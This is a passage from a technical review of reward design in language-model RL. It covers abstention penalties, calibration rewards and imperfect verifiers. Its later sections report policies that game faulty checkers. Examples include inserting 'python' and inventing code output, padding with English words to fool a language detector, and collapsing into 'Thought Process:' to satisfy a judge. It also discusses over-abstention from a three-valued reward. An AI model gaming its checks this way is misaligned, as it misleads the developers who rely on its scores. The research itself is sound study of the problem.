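After normalisation, the threshold still determines the sign of an abstention's advantage, which is positive when the share of right answers among the attempts is below $L/(1+L)$. In the group with two right answers and one wrong, that share is 67%, so the update discourages abstaining at $L = 1$ and encourages it at $L = 3$.

In a group with no right answers, however, the size of the penalty cancels out when GRPO divides by the standard deviation, so a penalty of 0.01 pushes the policy towards abstaining as hard as a penalty of 9. A lone abstention among 15 wrong answers gets an advantage of +3.87, as much as a lone correct answer would get in its place. Without that division, the abstention's advantage at $L = 1$ would be half the correct answer's. The division therefore strengthens the push towards abstaining on questions that the policy keeps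 getting wrong. If the policy comes to abstain in every response, all the advantages are 0 and it can't learn from that group to answer again.

### The argument about exams

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, use the arithmetic of guessing to explain why language models still state plausible falsehoods with confidence. They trace the falsehoods to pretraining, when a model learns to predict text. A model can't work out some facts, such as birthdays, because they follow no pattern. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, Kalai and colleagues expect the model to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong after pretraining.

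A model could avoid such errors by abstaining, but most tests don't reward it for doing so. Kalai and colleagues prove that when right answers score 1 and wrong answers and abstentions score 0, abstaining is never the best response, whatever the test-taker believes. In their example, model A abstains when it is unsure and never hallucinates, while model B differs only in guessing whenever A would abstain, and B scores higher. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined give no credit for abstaining. In the tenth, WildBench, a language model scores responses from 1 to 10, and the grading instructions may still lead it to score "I don't know" below a fair response that contains a hallucination.

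They conclude that adding more tests of hallucination won't help while the main leaderboards reward guessing. Instead, they want existing benchmarks to state a confidence threshold $t$ in each question. The instructions would tell the model to answer only if it is more than $t$ confident, because a mistake costs $t/(1-t)$ points, a right answer earns 1 and "I don't know" earns 0. The penalty is the $L$ that makes $t$ the threshold. They suggest thresholds of 0.5, 0.75 and 0.9, for which the formula gives penalties of 1, 3 and 9. (The preprint prints 2 for the middle one, which would put the threshold at 67%.)

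Some national exams, including India's JEE and earlier versions of the American SAT, have used similar penalties and told candidates about them. Stating the penalty also matters when comparing models, because with a hidden penalty the ranking depends on its size: a model that answers readily does best when the penalty is small, and a more cautious one when it is large. If each question states the penalty, one model can do best at every threshold by adjusting how readily it answers. The peer-reviewed version, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), appeared in *Nature* in May 2026.

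*On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) extends the argument to learned reward models. If these favour long, confident text, the policy learns to produce detailed fabrications. Abbott is unconvinced by the argument in his blog post *"Why language models hallucinate"— according to OpenAI*. He quotes OpenAI's example of a model that guesses a birthday and has a 1-in-365 chance of being right, where "I don't know" is certain to score zero. The arithmetic is hard to dispute, but it is less clear how much of the problem comes from scoring, since penalising wrong answers helps only if the model can tell which of its answers are doubtful. Developers may also have a commercial reason to keep rewarding guesses, because people used to getting an answer might leave an assistant that often declines to give one.

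Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that "correct", "incorrect" and "I don't know" are incomplete categories, because some errors are more serious than others and a model can express doubt in many other ways. Their proof is also about the best response to a score, which training may not find. The search agents that Xu, Lu and colleagues trained on F1 stopped answering even though guessing could only have helped their score. Experiments are therefore needed to determine whether a 1-or-0 reward makes policies guess more.

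### Refusals lost in training

In *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, Shi, Zhao and Song (2025) trained four models with PPO on about 40,000 competition problems from DeepScaleR. The reward was 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise. Every prompt included an instruction to put "I don't know" in the answer box if the model didn't know the answer.

They then tested the models on questions with no answer. UMWP contains math word problems that people marked as unanswerable, and SelfAware contains factual questions such as where all aliens are located. All four models refused less often after training. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's refusal rate on UMWP fell from 30% to 8%, so it gave an unsupported answer to 92% of the questions.

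To reverse this, they had OpenAI's o3-mini rewrite DeepScaleR problems so that they lacked a necessary fact or contradicted themselves. They replaced 10% of the training problems with these and gave a reward of 1 for refusing to answer them. Refusing an ordinary problem still earned 0. Each table cell gives the percentage after standard training, then after training with the replacements. SUM is a test set of 246 rewritten problems checked by people.

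| Model | Refusals, UMWP | Refusals, SelfAware | Refusals, SUM | Accuracy, GSM8K | Accuracy, AMC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1 → 81 | 1 → 94 | 1 → 73 | 90 → 88 | 55 → 47 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 8 → 85 | 9 → 99 | 2 → 90 | 90 → 85 | 57 → 50 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 0 → 4 | 16 → 35 | 0 → 1 | 80 → 80 | 57 → 47 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0 → 79 | 1 → 70 | 0 → 75 | 83 → 79 | 15 → 12 |

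The smallest model barely changed when the share was 10%, but refused about 90% of unanswerable questions when it was 30%. Accuracy on problems with answers usually fell by a few points. The larger falls on AMC are uncertain because that test has only 40 problems, although the researchers averaged eight runs. Faulty rewrites may explain some of the loss. Only 87% of o3-mini's changes were correct in a hand check, so training probably rewarded refusals on some problems that had answers.

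The SelfAware result can't show on its own that the training transferred from mathematics to facts, because every SelfAware question in the test was unanswerable and a model that refused every factual question would score 100%. All five tests with answers were in mathematics or physics, so the experiment didn't measure whether the models would also refuse factual questions that have answers. Shi and colleagues interpret the result as evidence that the models had learned to recognise the limits of their knowledge. However, the experiment taught the models to spot defective questions, which is a different skill from spotting a good question whose answer they don't know, and the reward still favoured guessing on good questions.

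### A separate reward for abstaining

To handle good questions that the model can't answer, Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *TruthRL*, gave a reward of 1 for a right answer, 0 for an abstention and −1 for a wrong answer (the case $L = 1$). They used GRPO to train Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on CRAG, a set of factual questions, both with and without retrieved documents. For comparison, they trained the same models with 1 for a right answer and −1 for anything else, which is the same as the 1-or-0 reward under GRPO.

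The table averages results over four test sets: CRAG, Natural Questions (questions that people typed into Google), and HotpotQA and MuSiQue, whose questions each require several facts. Each cell gives the percentages of right answers, wrong answers and abstentions, in that order. The abstention rate is 100% minus the reported rates of right and wrong answers.

| Model and setting | Before training | Two-valued reward | Three-valued reward |
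|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, no documents | 32.1 / 53.1 / 14.8 | 36.7 / 63.3 / 0.0 | 31.0 / 20.5 / 48.5 |
| Llama, with documents | 37.7 / 54.1 / 8.2 | 52.2 / 47.7 / 0.1 | 44.4 / 18.8 / 36.8 |
| Qwen, no documents | 22.7 / 61.4 / 15.9 | 28.6 / 70.6 / 0.8 | 18.6 / 12.9 / 68.5 |
| Qwen, with documents | 38.6 / 46.5 / 14.9 | 47.9 / 50.1 / 2.0 | 37.6 / 14.6 / 47.8 |

The two-valued reward produced the most right answers in every row and nearly eliminated abstention, as Kalai and colleagues' argument predicts. Without documents, it also led to more wrong answers than before training, because the models guessed where they had previously abstained. The three-valued reward led to far fewer wrong answers and somewhat fewer right ones than the two-valued reward. On a subset of CRAG questions that almost no method could answer, Llama abstained 84.5% of the time and was wrong the other 15.5%.

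Wei, Yang and colleagues also varied the reward for abstaining while keeping the rewards for right and wrong answers at 1 and −1. The results below are for Llama on CRAG with documents.

| Reward for abstaining | Implied threshold (calculated) | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 25% | 57.7% | 26.9% | 15.4% |
| 0 | 50% | 56.6% | 19.4% | 24.0% |
| +0.5 | 75% | 50.5% | 15.8% | 33.7% |

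The model became more cautious as the threshold rose. Raising it from 25% to 50% cut wrong answers by 7.5 points and right answers by 1.1 points. Raising it from 50% to 75% cut wrong answers by 3.6 points and right answers by 6.1 points, so about 63% of the answers the model gave up in that step were right. This is consistent with an ideal policy, which would give up the answers that are between 50% and 75% likely to be right.

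Wei, Yang and colleagues prefer a reward of 0 for abstaining because it gives the highest "truthfulness" score, which they define as the share of right answers minus the share of wrong ones. But this score is the average reward under that same setting. If each abstention counted for half a point, the model trained with +0.5 for abstaining would score higher than the one trained with 0, by 51.6 to 49.2. The best setting depends on how harmful a wrong answer is compared with no answer.

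They also tried to teach the policy which questions it couldn't answer. Before training, they sampled 256 responses to each question and marked the question as unknown if none was right. During training, the policy earned 1 point for abstaining on an unknown question. Adding this rule to the three-valued reward lowered the average truthfulness score from 25.6 to 23.2. They attribute the drop to the labels going out of date as the policy learns.

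### A reward that follows what the model knows

*KARL* (Gao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) avoids outdated labels by judging each question from the current GRPO group. Right answers earn 1 and wrong answers earn −1. Abstentions earn −1 if at least one response in the group is right, and 1 if none is.

This rule lets the policy answer at much lower confidence than the three-valued reward does. If the other seven responses in a group of eight are all attempts, each with probability $p$ of being right, an abstention earns 1 only if all seven are wrong, which has probability $(1-p)^7$. An answer earns 1 with probability $p$, so answering has the higher expected reward when $p > (1-p)^7$, or when $p$ is above about 20%. This threshold falls as the group grows, even though the rewards stay the same, and with 16 responses it is about 13%.

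Their method, also called KARL, has two stages. In the first, half of the questions use the 1-or-0 reward and half use the new rule, so that the policy learns to answer what it can without losing the ability to abstain. In the second, every question uses the new rule. When the whole first stage used the 1-or-0 reward, abstentions disappeared and never returned, because GRPO can reinforce only the responses that the policy samples. The final model from that run gave 55.5% right answers, 44.5% wrong ones and no abstentions on Natural Questions. With the new rule alone, the figures were 36.0%, 14.0% and 50.0%.

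They trained the same two instruction-tuned models as Wei, Yang and colleagues, but on 19,200 examples from Natural Questions, with Llama-3.3-70B as the judge. They also tested the models on trivia, biomedical questions from BioASQ and multiple-choice science questions from ARC-Challenge. Each cell again gives right answers, wrong answers and abstentions.

| Model and test | Before training | Two-valued reward | Three-valued reward | KARL |
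|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, Natural Questions | 38.7 / 55.3 / 6.0 | 56.3 / 43.7 / 0.0 | 34.9 / 11.5 / 53.6 | 42.7 / 16.7 / 40.6 |
| Llama, TriviaQA | 71.6 / 27.1 / 1.3 | 76.8 / 23.2 / 0.0 | 61.4 / 6.3 / 32.3 | 67.9 / 8.6 / 23.5 |
| Llama, BioASQ | 55.8 / 43.9 / 0.3 | 66.0 / 34.0 / 0.0 | 39.0 / 4.0 / 57.0 | 57.7 / 9.5 / 32.8 |
| Llama, ARC-Challenge | 81.7 / 18.0 / 0.3 | 82.4 / 17.6 / 0.0 | 71.9 / 10.0 / 18.1 | 80.0 / 10.9 / 9.1 |
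| Qwen, Natural Questions | 23.0 / 44.5 / 32.5 | 37.0 / 63.0 / 0.0 | 11.9 / 5.1 / 83.0 | 26.3 / 24.2 / 49.5 |
| Qwen, TriviaQA | 49.7 / 33.3 / 17.0 | 64.2 / 35.8 / 0.0 | 39.2 / 8.6 / 52.2 | 51.7 / 17.4 / 30.9 |
| Qwen, BioASQ | 43.2 / 35.0 / 21.8 | 60.7 / 39.3 / 0.0 | 25.2 / 7.0 / 67.8 | 43.0 / 21.8 / 35.2 |
| Qwen, ARC-Challenge | 88.0 / 11.1 / 0.9 | 87.6 / 12.4 / 0.0 | 83.6 / 8.2 / 8.2 | 87.2 / 10.5 / 2.3 |

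KARL kept each model's accuracy roughly where it was before training and, in most cases, greatly reduced wrong answers. On most tests, though, models trained with KARL gave far fewer right answers than those trained with the two-valued reward, so training could have made them more accurate.

### Do models abstain too often?

Gao and colleagues object that the three-valued reward leads to an "abstention trap". Early in training, many groups contain only wrong answers and abstentions, and in each of these GRPO pushes the policy towards abstaining. In their run with the smallest batch size, 64, the policy soon abstained on every question and stopped learning.

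A model abstains too often if the answers it withholds would have been right often enough to exceed the threshold. A fall in right answers alone doesn't prove this, because some of the lost answers were lucky guesses. On Natural Questions, KARL's version of Llama gave 7.8 points more right answers and 5.2 points more wrong ones than the version with the three-valued reward. About 60% of the extra answers were right, so by this estimate the three-valued version was too cautious for a threshold of 50%.

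By the same calculation, it was too cautious in seven of the eight rows, with 55% to 90% of the extra answers right. The exception is Qwen on Natural Questions, where 43% were right. At a threshold of 75%, it was too cautious in only two rows, Llama on BioASQ (77%) and Llama on ARC-Challenge (90%). These are net differences between separately trained models, so they don't show which questions a model should have answered. But they suggest that the objection is right for users who consider a wrong answer about as bad as a right answer is good, and mostly wrong for those who consider it three times as bad.

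Wei, Yang and colleagues' own results show much less excess caution than Gao and colleagues' rerun. When Llama had documents, it gave 7.8 percentage points fewer right answers and 28.9 points fewer wrong ones under the three-valued reward than under the two-valued one, so only about 21% of the withheld answers would have been right. That share was between 12% and 22% in their other three settings, and between 30% and 58% in the rerun.

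The same reward also led to very different abstention rates in the two studies. On Natural Questions without documents, Llama abstained 25% of the time after Wei, Yang and colleagues' training and 54% after Gao and colleagues' rerun. The studies trained on different questions, which may explain some of the gap, and researchers may tune a rival method less carefully than their own. The three-valued reward can make a model abstain too often, but the reward alone doesn't determine how often it abstains. Developers need to track right answers, wrong answers and abstentions separately to notice excessive abstention.

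### Rewarding an honest percentage

Instead of choosing a threshold during training, a developer can have the policy state its confidence with every answer. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, do this with a method called RLCR. If $c$ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and $q$ is the stated confidence between 0 and 1, the reward is

$$r = c - (q - c)^2$$

The squared term is the Brier score, a measure that forecasters use. A right answer with 90% confidence earns 0.99, a wrong one with 90% confidence earns −0.81, and a wrong one with 10% confidence earns −0.01.

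For an answer that is right with probability $p$, the average reward is highest when the stated confidence $q$ equals $p$. The average squared error is then $p(1-p)$, so the average reward is $p - p(1-p) = p^2$. This grows with $p$, so the policy does best by giving the answer most likely to be right and stating the true probability that it is right.

Not every score that rewards honest forecasts has this property. If a logarithmic score replaces the Brier score, an honest forecast earns $p + p\ln p + (1-p)\ln(1-p)$ on average. At $p = 0.5$ this is about −0.19, while a deliberately wrong answer with zero confidence earns 0. The policy earns more from such a wrong answer whenever $p$ is below about 0.65.

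Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO on 20,000 HotpotQA questions. For some questions, they had removed one or both of the paragraphs needed for the answer. In a separate experiment, they trained the model on 15,000 mathematics problems. The table compares RLCR with a reward for correctness alone. Calibration error is the average gap between stated confidence and accuracy after sorting answers into ten bands by confidence.

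| Test | Before training | Correctness only | RLCR |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA, accuracy | 39.7% | 63.0% | 62.1% |
| HotpotQA, calibration error | 0.53 | 0.37 | 0.03 |
| Six other datasets, accuracy | 53.3% | 53.9% | 56.2% |
| Six other datasets, calibration error | 0.40 | 0.46 | 0.21 |
| Mathematics, accuracy | 56.1% | 72.9% | 72.7% |
| Mathematics, calibration error | 0.39 | 0.26 | 0.10 |

The study reports no abstention rates, because its method scores each answer together with a stated confidence instead of rewarding abstention. On HotpotQA, the share of answers that weren't right was almost the same after RLCR (37.9%) as after training for correctness alone (37.0%), but the model's stated confidence became a better warning of errors. After training for correctness alone, the model's calibration error and Brier score were both 0.37, the values it would get if it always claimed certainty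 and was right 63% of the time.

The reward improved calibration more than the instruction to think about uncertainty did. When Damani and colleagues prompted the model trained for correctness alone to analyse its uncertainty, its calibration error fell only from 0.37 to 0.34. The RLCR model reached 0.09 even without writing such an analysis.

A user of an RLCR model can set a threshold after training, for example by hiding every answer with a stated confidence below 75%. But good calibration doesn't guarantee that the percentages separate right answers from wrong ones. A model that output 62% confidence for every HotpotQA answer would be almost perfectly calibrated but wouldn't help the user choose which answers to hide. Its Brier score would be about 0.24, not much worse than RLCR's 0.21. Given one right and one wrong answer from HotpotQA, the RLCR model assigns higher confidence to the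 right one about 69% of the time. On unfamiliar datasets, its calibration is also worse, with an error of 0.21.

The percentages also depend on the verifier. Damani and colleagues used exact string match on HotpotQA, so the policy learned to predict whether its answer would match the stored string. If the reference is "George Eliot" with no aliases, a policy that answers "Mary Ann Evans" earns the most by stating zero confidence, even though the answer is right.

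## What a faulty check does to training

A policy that states zero confidence in "Mary Ann Evans" has learned one particular fault of its verifier. Other faults affect training differently, and their effects depend largely on whether the errors are random or follow a pattern. Random errors are simpler to analyze because a short derivation predicts their effect.

### How random errors weaken the signal

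Suppose a verifier accepts a share $a$ of wrong answers and rejects a share $b$ of correct ones, and every accepted answer earns 1. A correct answer then earns $1-b$ on average and a wrong one earns $a$. The gap between them is

$$J = (1-b) - a = 1 - a - b$$

Youden's index is the rate at which a verifier accepts correct answers minus the rate at which it accepts wrong ones. It is 1 for a perfect verifier and 0 for one that accepts wrong answers as often as correct ones. Because GRPO subtracts the group's average reward, the policy can learn which answers to prefer only from the difference between the two rates.

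Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025) studied a rule checker and a model judge in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*, and Gupta and Joshi give the error rates of both on MATH-500. The last two columns add the effect of GRPO's division by the standard deviation, which makes the gap $J/\sigma$, where $\sigma = \sqrt{q(1-q)}$ and $q$ is the share of all answers that the verifier accepts.

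| Verifier | Wrong answers accepted, $a$ | Correct answers rejected, $b$ | $J$ | Signal kept if 50% of answers are correct (calculated) | Signal kept if 10% are correct (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule checker | 0% | 10.4% | 0.90 | 90% | 94% |
| Model judge | 33.6% | 16.2% | 0.50 | 51% | 31% |

The judge does worse on hard questions because most of the answers it accepts there are wrong. If 100 of 1,000 answers are correct, it accepts about 84 of those and 302 of the 900 wrong ones.

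The derivation assumes that every wrong answer has the same chance of passing and every correct answer the same chance of failing, regardless of the question or the wording of the answer. It also assumes that these chances stay constant as the policy changes. Real verifiers break both assumptions. For example, a string comparison always rejects 12/36 when the reference answer is 1/3, even though the two are equal.

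### Learning, drift and collapse

Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, extended this reasoning from a single update to a whole training run. Let $p$ be the probability that the policy answers a given prompt wrongly. In the simplest version of their model, with one kind of correct answer and one kind of wrong answer, GRPO changes $p$ at the rate

$$\frac{dp}{dt} = -\eta \, \frac{J}{\sigma(p)} \, p^2 (1-p)^2$$

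where $\eta$ is the learning rate. Everything on the right except $J$ is positive, so the sign of $J$ determines the direction. When $J$ is positive, wrong answers die out. When it is zero, the policy only drifts, and when it is negative, wrong answers take over. The size of $J$ affects the speed alone, so a noisy run should eventually become as accurate as a clean one.

To test this, they trained Qwen2.5-3B on 10,239 Python programming problems. They judged each program the model wrote with unit tests, which run it on sample inputs, then flipped some of the verdicts at random. The table shows accuracy on 594 other problems, averaged over five runs. Accuracy before training was 12.8%.

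| $J$ | Wrong programs accepted | Correct programs rejected | Accuracy after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0% | 0% | 20.8% |
| 0.7 | 20% | 10% | 18.6% |
| 0.3 | 0% | 70% | 16.0% |
| 0.3 | 70% | 0% | 14.6% |
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 13.4% |
| −0.1 | 60% | 50% | 0.2% |

The results support the prediction about the sign of $J$. They don't show that noisy runs catch up, because the noisy runs were still behind when training stopped after 1,410 steps.

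At $J = 0.3$, false positives lower the score by 1.4 points more than false negatives do, a difference of about eight problems. Rad and colleagues say that their theory supports this result, citing how fast errors disappear late in training. But those rates suggest that false negatives do more harm, because the share of wrong answers shrinks as $1/t^2$ when the verifier makes no false negatives and only as $1/t$ when it makes some.

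The normalised gap $J/\sigma$ offers a better explanation. If every problem had the starting accuracy of 12.8%, the gap in large groups would be about 1.56 with only false negatives and 0.68 with only false positives. In groups of eight, as in the experiment, false negatives still do less harm, but the ratio between the two signals falls from 2.3 to about 1.25 because false negatives leave 73% of groups with no accepted answer. Once the policy gets more than half of its answers right, false negatives do more harm than false positives. So false positives should do more harm on hard questions, and false negatives on questions that the policy mostly answers correctly.

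The claim that noisy runs catch up also holds only without the penalty for moving away from the reference model. With the penalty, training settles where the push from the reward balances the pull towards the reference model. A smaller $J$ weakens the push, so the policy stays closer to the reference model and its final accuracy is lower, however long it trains.

### Errors that follow a pattern

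A policy can learn to trigger a verifier's errors if they depend on what it writes, but not if they are random. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) calls errors that depend on the policy's output systematic, and studies them using sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. A program can compute the exact answers, so the researchers could plant a known fault in the verifier and still track the policy's true accuracy.

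Qwen3-1.7B-Base and OLMo3-7B were trained for 500 steps with DAPO's variant of GRPO, using 64 new problems per step and four responses to each. The table shows true accuracy on 500 other problems.

| Planted fault | Qwen3-1.7B | OLMo3-7B | Pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85.6% | 93.5% | |
| Accepts 50% of wrong answers at random | 82.2% | 87.4% | Delay |
| Rejects 50% of correct answers at random | 84.1% | 80.0% | Delay |
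| Rejects correct answers that use a common LaTeX marker | 85.2% | 93.0% | Delay |
| Accepts answers within 10% of the true value | 69.2% | 54.3% | Plateau |
| Accepts any response containing "Certainly" | 64.3% | 54.3% | Plateau |
| Accepts any response containing "python" | 0.6% | 2.0% | Collapse |

The untrained Qwen model scored 20.6% or 53.3%, depending on how random the sampling was, so a plateau at 64.3% may be only a modest improvement. "Delay" also understates the problem with OLMo's 80.0%, since 500 steps didn't close the gap. The OLMo run did worse than the one with random false positives, as the normalised gap predicts for a model that gets most answers right. In the Qwen runs, the order was reversed.

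Systematic false negatives did little harm because the policy learned to avoid them. In an extreme case, the verifier rejected every answer written in English. Qwen learned to answer in Chinese, and OLMo learned to insert repetitive English words that misled the language detector. Similarly, a policy whose verifier recognises only "George Eliot" can learn to prefer the pen name if it already uses that name sometimes. But if a verifier rejects every answer in some subject, the policy has no accepted answers to switch to, so it learns nothing about that subject.

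A check that accepts near misses has a different effect. By about step 50, almost all of the policy's wrong answers were close enough to pass. Nearly every group then contained four rewards of 1, so the advantages in those groups were all 0 and learning stalled. The policy kept what it had learned, because getting closer to the true value is a step towards getting it exactly right.

Egashira and colleagues then halved the accepted range so that it lay entirely on one side of the true value. The verifier accepted fewer wrong answers at the start, but the policy ended up less accurate, especially for OLMo. The researchers suggest that a one-sided range trains the policy to overestimate or underestimate.

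### Why "python" did more damage than "Certainly"

Both words earned the full reward regardless of the answer. With "Certainly", the policy opened with the word and then did the arithmetic normally. With "python", it wrote code and invented the output, though nothing ran the code. One such response gave −33.054 for the sum above, whose answer is 79.637. Training reinforced the habit that came with each word, so with "python", invented outputs replaced real calculation.

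To measure this, Egashira and colleagues define the conditional advantage of a trigger $t$:

$$C(t) = \frac{1}{|S_t|} \sum_{y_i \in S_t} A^*(y_i)$$

Here $S_t$ is the set of responses that contain the trigger, and $A^*$ is the advantage each response would get from a verifier that made no errors. Suppose two of four responses are correct, so the advantages are +1, +1, −1 and −1. A trigger's conditional advantage is then +1 if it appears only in the two correct responses, −1 if it appears only in the two wrong ones, and 0 if it appears in one of each.

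They trained about 60 OLMo models, each with a different three-word phrase as the trigger. The phrases came from between 5% and 15% of the untrained model's responses. Four examples show the main outcomes:

| Trigger phrase | Initial frequency | Conditional advantage | Final true reward | What the policy learned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "to the result" | 12.1% | +0.27 | 0.68 | To use the phrase in ordinary working |
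| "add the first" | 5.1% | +0.21 | 0.72 | To use the phrase in ordinary working |
| "reason step by" | 12.8% | −0.13 | 0.02 | To repeat the prompt without answering |
| "let me verify" | 5.9% | −0.14 | 0.89 | To answer correctly without the phrase |

Phrases with a positive conditional advantage spread along with correct reasoning and led to a plateau. The last two phrases have nearly the same negative value, but the more common one ruined the policy while the rarer one disappeared. The model of Rad and colleagues may explain why. It predicts that GRPO will concentrate on whichever kind of correct answer was most probable at the start. The update depends only on rewards, so something similar should happen when correct answers compete with wrong ones that also pass the check.

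A rare trigger, here one that appears in about one response in 20, isn't necessarily safe. The opening brace that fooled Huang and colleagues' fine-tuned judge was presumably much less common at first, but their policy still learned to use it after about 450 steps.

The collapse also shows a limit of the analysis based on $J$. The verifier with the "python" fault never rejected a correct answer, so $b$ was 0 and $J = 1 - a$ could not be negative. The random-error model therefore predicts learning or drift, but accuracy fell almost to zero. A trigger makes some wrong answers much more likely to pass than others, and the average rate $a$ does not capture this difference.

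The overall pattern held across three random seeds, two other training algorithms and a 32-billion-parameter OLMo model, but the starting model made a difference. Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct never wrote "python", so that fault did it no harm. The tolerance for near misses hurt it more than it hurt the base models, probably because it could already produce nearly correct answers. At a tolerance of 0.0001, which accepts 10,001 for 10,000, training reached only a plateau, and at every other tolerance it collapsed.

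Using an exact verifier at every tenth step turned the plateaus into delays, but preventing the collapse required using it at every second step. In most cases the policy kept the trigger and learned to combine it with correct arithmetic. For factual answers, the counterpart to an exact verifier might be a more expensive judge with access to sources, which would also make errors.

Planted faults are simpler than real ones, but real judges can fail in the same way. Gupta and Joshi report that when Zhao and colleagues trained a policy against a judge that tended to accept generic openings, 94% of the policy's outputs became the words "Thought Process:". They also describe an experiment by Li, Wu and Liu in which five of ten training runs collapsed, mostly into empty answers.

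Other patterned errors are hard to exploit. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) examines training with unit tests that let some faulty programs through. The tests inflated the training reward by about 8 points, but false positives didn't become more common over 800 steps, and accuracy under stricter tests hardly changed. Nearly half of the undeserved reward still went to programs with real bugs, mostly on a minority of tasks that inspecting the tests beforehand could have identified.

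### Correcting the update for known error rates

If a developer knows the verifier's error rates, it seems natural to correct for them. Cai and colleagues propose two ways. The backward correction replaces the verdict $\tilde{r}$, which is 1 or 0, with

$$\hat{r} = \frac{\tilde{r} - a}{1 - a - b}$$

With the model judge's error rates, an accepted answer gets a reward of $(1 - 0.336)/0.502 \approx 1.32$ and a rejected one gets $-0.336/0.502 \approx -0.67$. A correct answer then earns $0.838 \times 1.32 - 0.162 \times 0.67 \approx 1$ on average, and a wrong one earns 0, just as with a perfect verifier. The drawback is that dividing by $J$ also magnifies every random fluctuation, making it ten times as large when $J$ is 0.1.

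The forward correction needs only the false negative rate, $b$, and doesn't divide by $J$. It multiplies the update for each accepted answer by $b$ and for each rejected answer by $b - 1$. These weights average 0 for correct answers and $-J$ for wrong ones. Training therefore lowers the probability of wrong answers, and that probability shifts to correct ones.

To estimate $b$ during training, the researchers send a random 10% of the rule checker's rejections to TinyV, the small model that rechecks rejected answers. Suppose the rules accept 500 of 1,000 answers and TinyV reverses 10 of the 50 rejections it receives. That suggests about 100 of the 500 rejected answers are correct, so $b$ is about $100/600$, or 17%. The estimate assumes that the rules accept no wrong answers and that TinyV judges its sample correctly.

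The table shows average accuracy on six mathematics tests when the errors were the verifiers' own. "Appeals" means that the reward includes TinyV's reversals.

| Policy | Before training | Rules | Model judge | Rules + appeals | Rules + appeals + forward correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 20.3 | 31.6 | 27.0 | 30.1 | 33.7 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 45.2 | 50.8 | 49.6 | 51.2 | 53.2 |
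| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 12.6 | 15.9 | 8.7 | 14.1 | 17.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 25.2 | 41.1 | 29.6 | 39.3 | 43.1 |

The forward correction scored 1.4 to 2.4 points higher than rules alone. When each policy had eight attempts per problem, the correction scored slightly lower than rules alone on two of the four. Training with the judge's reward left Llama less accurate than before, which random errors with a $J$ of 0.50 shouldn't do. This suggests the judge's errors followed a pattern the policy could exploit, although the study doesn't identify one.

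It is less clear why the corrections work. Under the corrections' own assumptions, the uncorrected update already points in the right direction on average and is only smaller by a factor of $J$, so Egashira and colleagues describe the correction as effectively a change in the learning rate. Plain GRPO would cancel both corrections, since each only rescales and shifts the verdicts. Cai and colleagues therefore skip the division by the group's standard deviation, and in the forward version they don't subtract the group's average either. Their corrected runs differ from plain GRPO in both the correction and the normalization, and the reported comparisons don't separate the effects of the two.

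Some of their uncorrected runs also did surprisingly badly. In one test, the verifier accepted 20% of wrong answers and rejected 5% or 45% of correct ones, depending on their format, so $J$ was at least 0.35. Plain GRPO lowered Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B's average from 20.3 to 17.6, while the backward and forward corrections raised it to 31.2 and 31.9. In another test, uncorrected noise in mathematical training cut Llama's score on ARC-Challenge from 73.9% to 43.9%, and both corrections prevented this. A weaker signal alone wouldn't explain such large losses. The corrections may have stabilised training in some way unrelated to the error rates.

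Neither correction can undo an error that the policy has learned to trigger. Both give every accepted response the same value, so a response that passes because it contains "python" is valued the same as a correct one. Gupta and Joshi found no test of either method against exploitable false positives. The corrections also don't repair wrong reference answers. The forward version is PGFC, which made little difference in Zhu and Kang's tests, even with the true error rate.

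### "Good enough" and "destructive"

Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye called their 2026 paper *An Imperfect Verifier Is Good Enough*, while Zhu and Kang called noisy data destructive in their title. In a survey preprint from October 2026, independent researchers Gupta and Joshi attribute the conflict to the kind of error. The reassuring results come mainly from verdicts flipped at random, whereas Zhu and Kang's wrong references reward the same false answer every time.

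At low error rates, the two papers largely agree. Plesner and colleagues flipped the verdicts of up to 15% of whole groups and stayed within 2 points of the clean run, and Zhu and Kang lost 1.5 points with 10% of labels wrong. But when Plesner and colleagues used real verifiers, training with a 4-billion-parameter judge reached a best reward of 0.704, compared with 0.871 for a 30-billion-parameter one. The claim in their title is therefore better supported for random flips than for small judges.

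The strongest evidence that training can tolerate faulty rewards comes from Lv, Xie and colleagues (2025), who flipped the rewards on 40% of questions. According to Gupta and Joshi, Qwen2.5-7B still improved from 4.8% to 72.0% on MATH-500, compared with 75.9% without flips. Many different wrong answers earn the reward on a flipped question, so no single wrong answer gets all the reinforcement. But Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when only 30% of questions had flipped rewards, even though $J$ was still 0.4.

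That difference between models matters because 44 of the 46 surveyed studies that train a policy use a Qwen model, mostly on mathematical tasks, and Qwen may be unusually tolerant of faulty rewards. In one study, random rewards raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on MATH-500 by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 for correct rewards, while Llama models gained little or got worse. When given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, the same Qwen model could reproduce the rest for 54.6% of the problems, compared with only 3.8% for Llama-3.1-8B. Researchers still dispute what causes the gains from random rewards, but some of Qwen's apparent tolerance may come from earlier training on the same problems.

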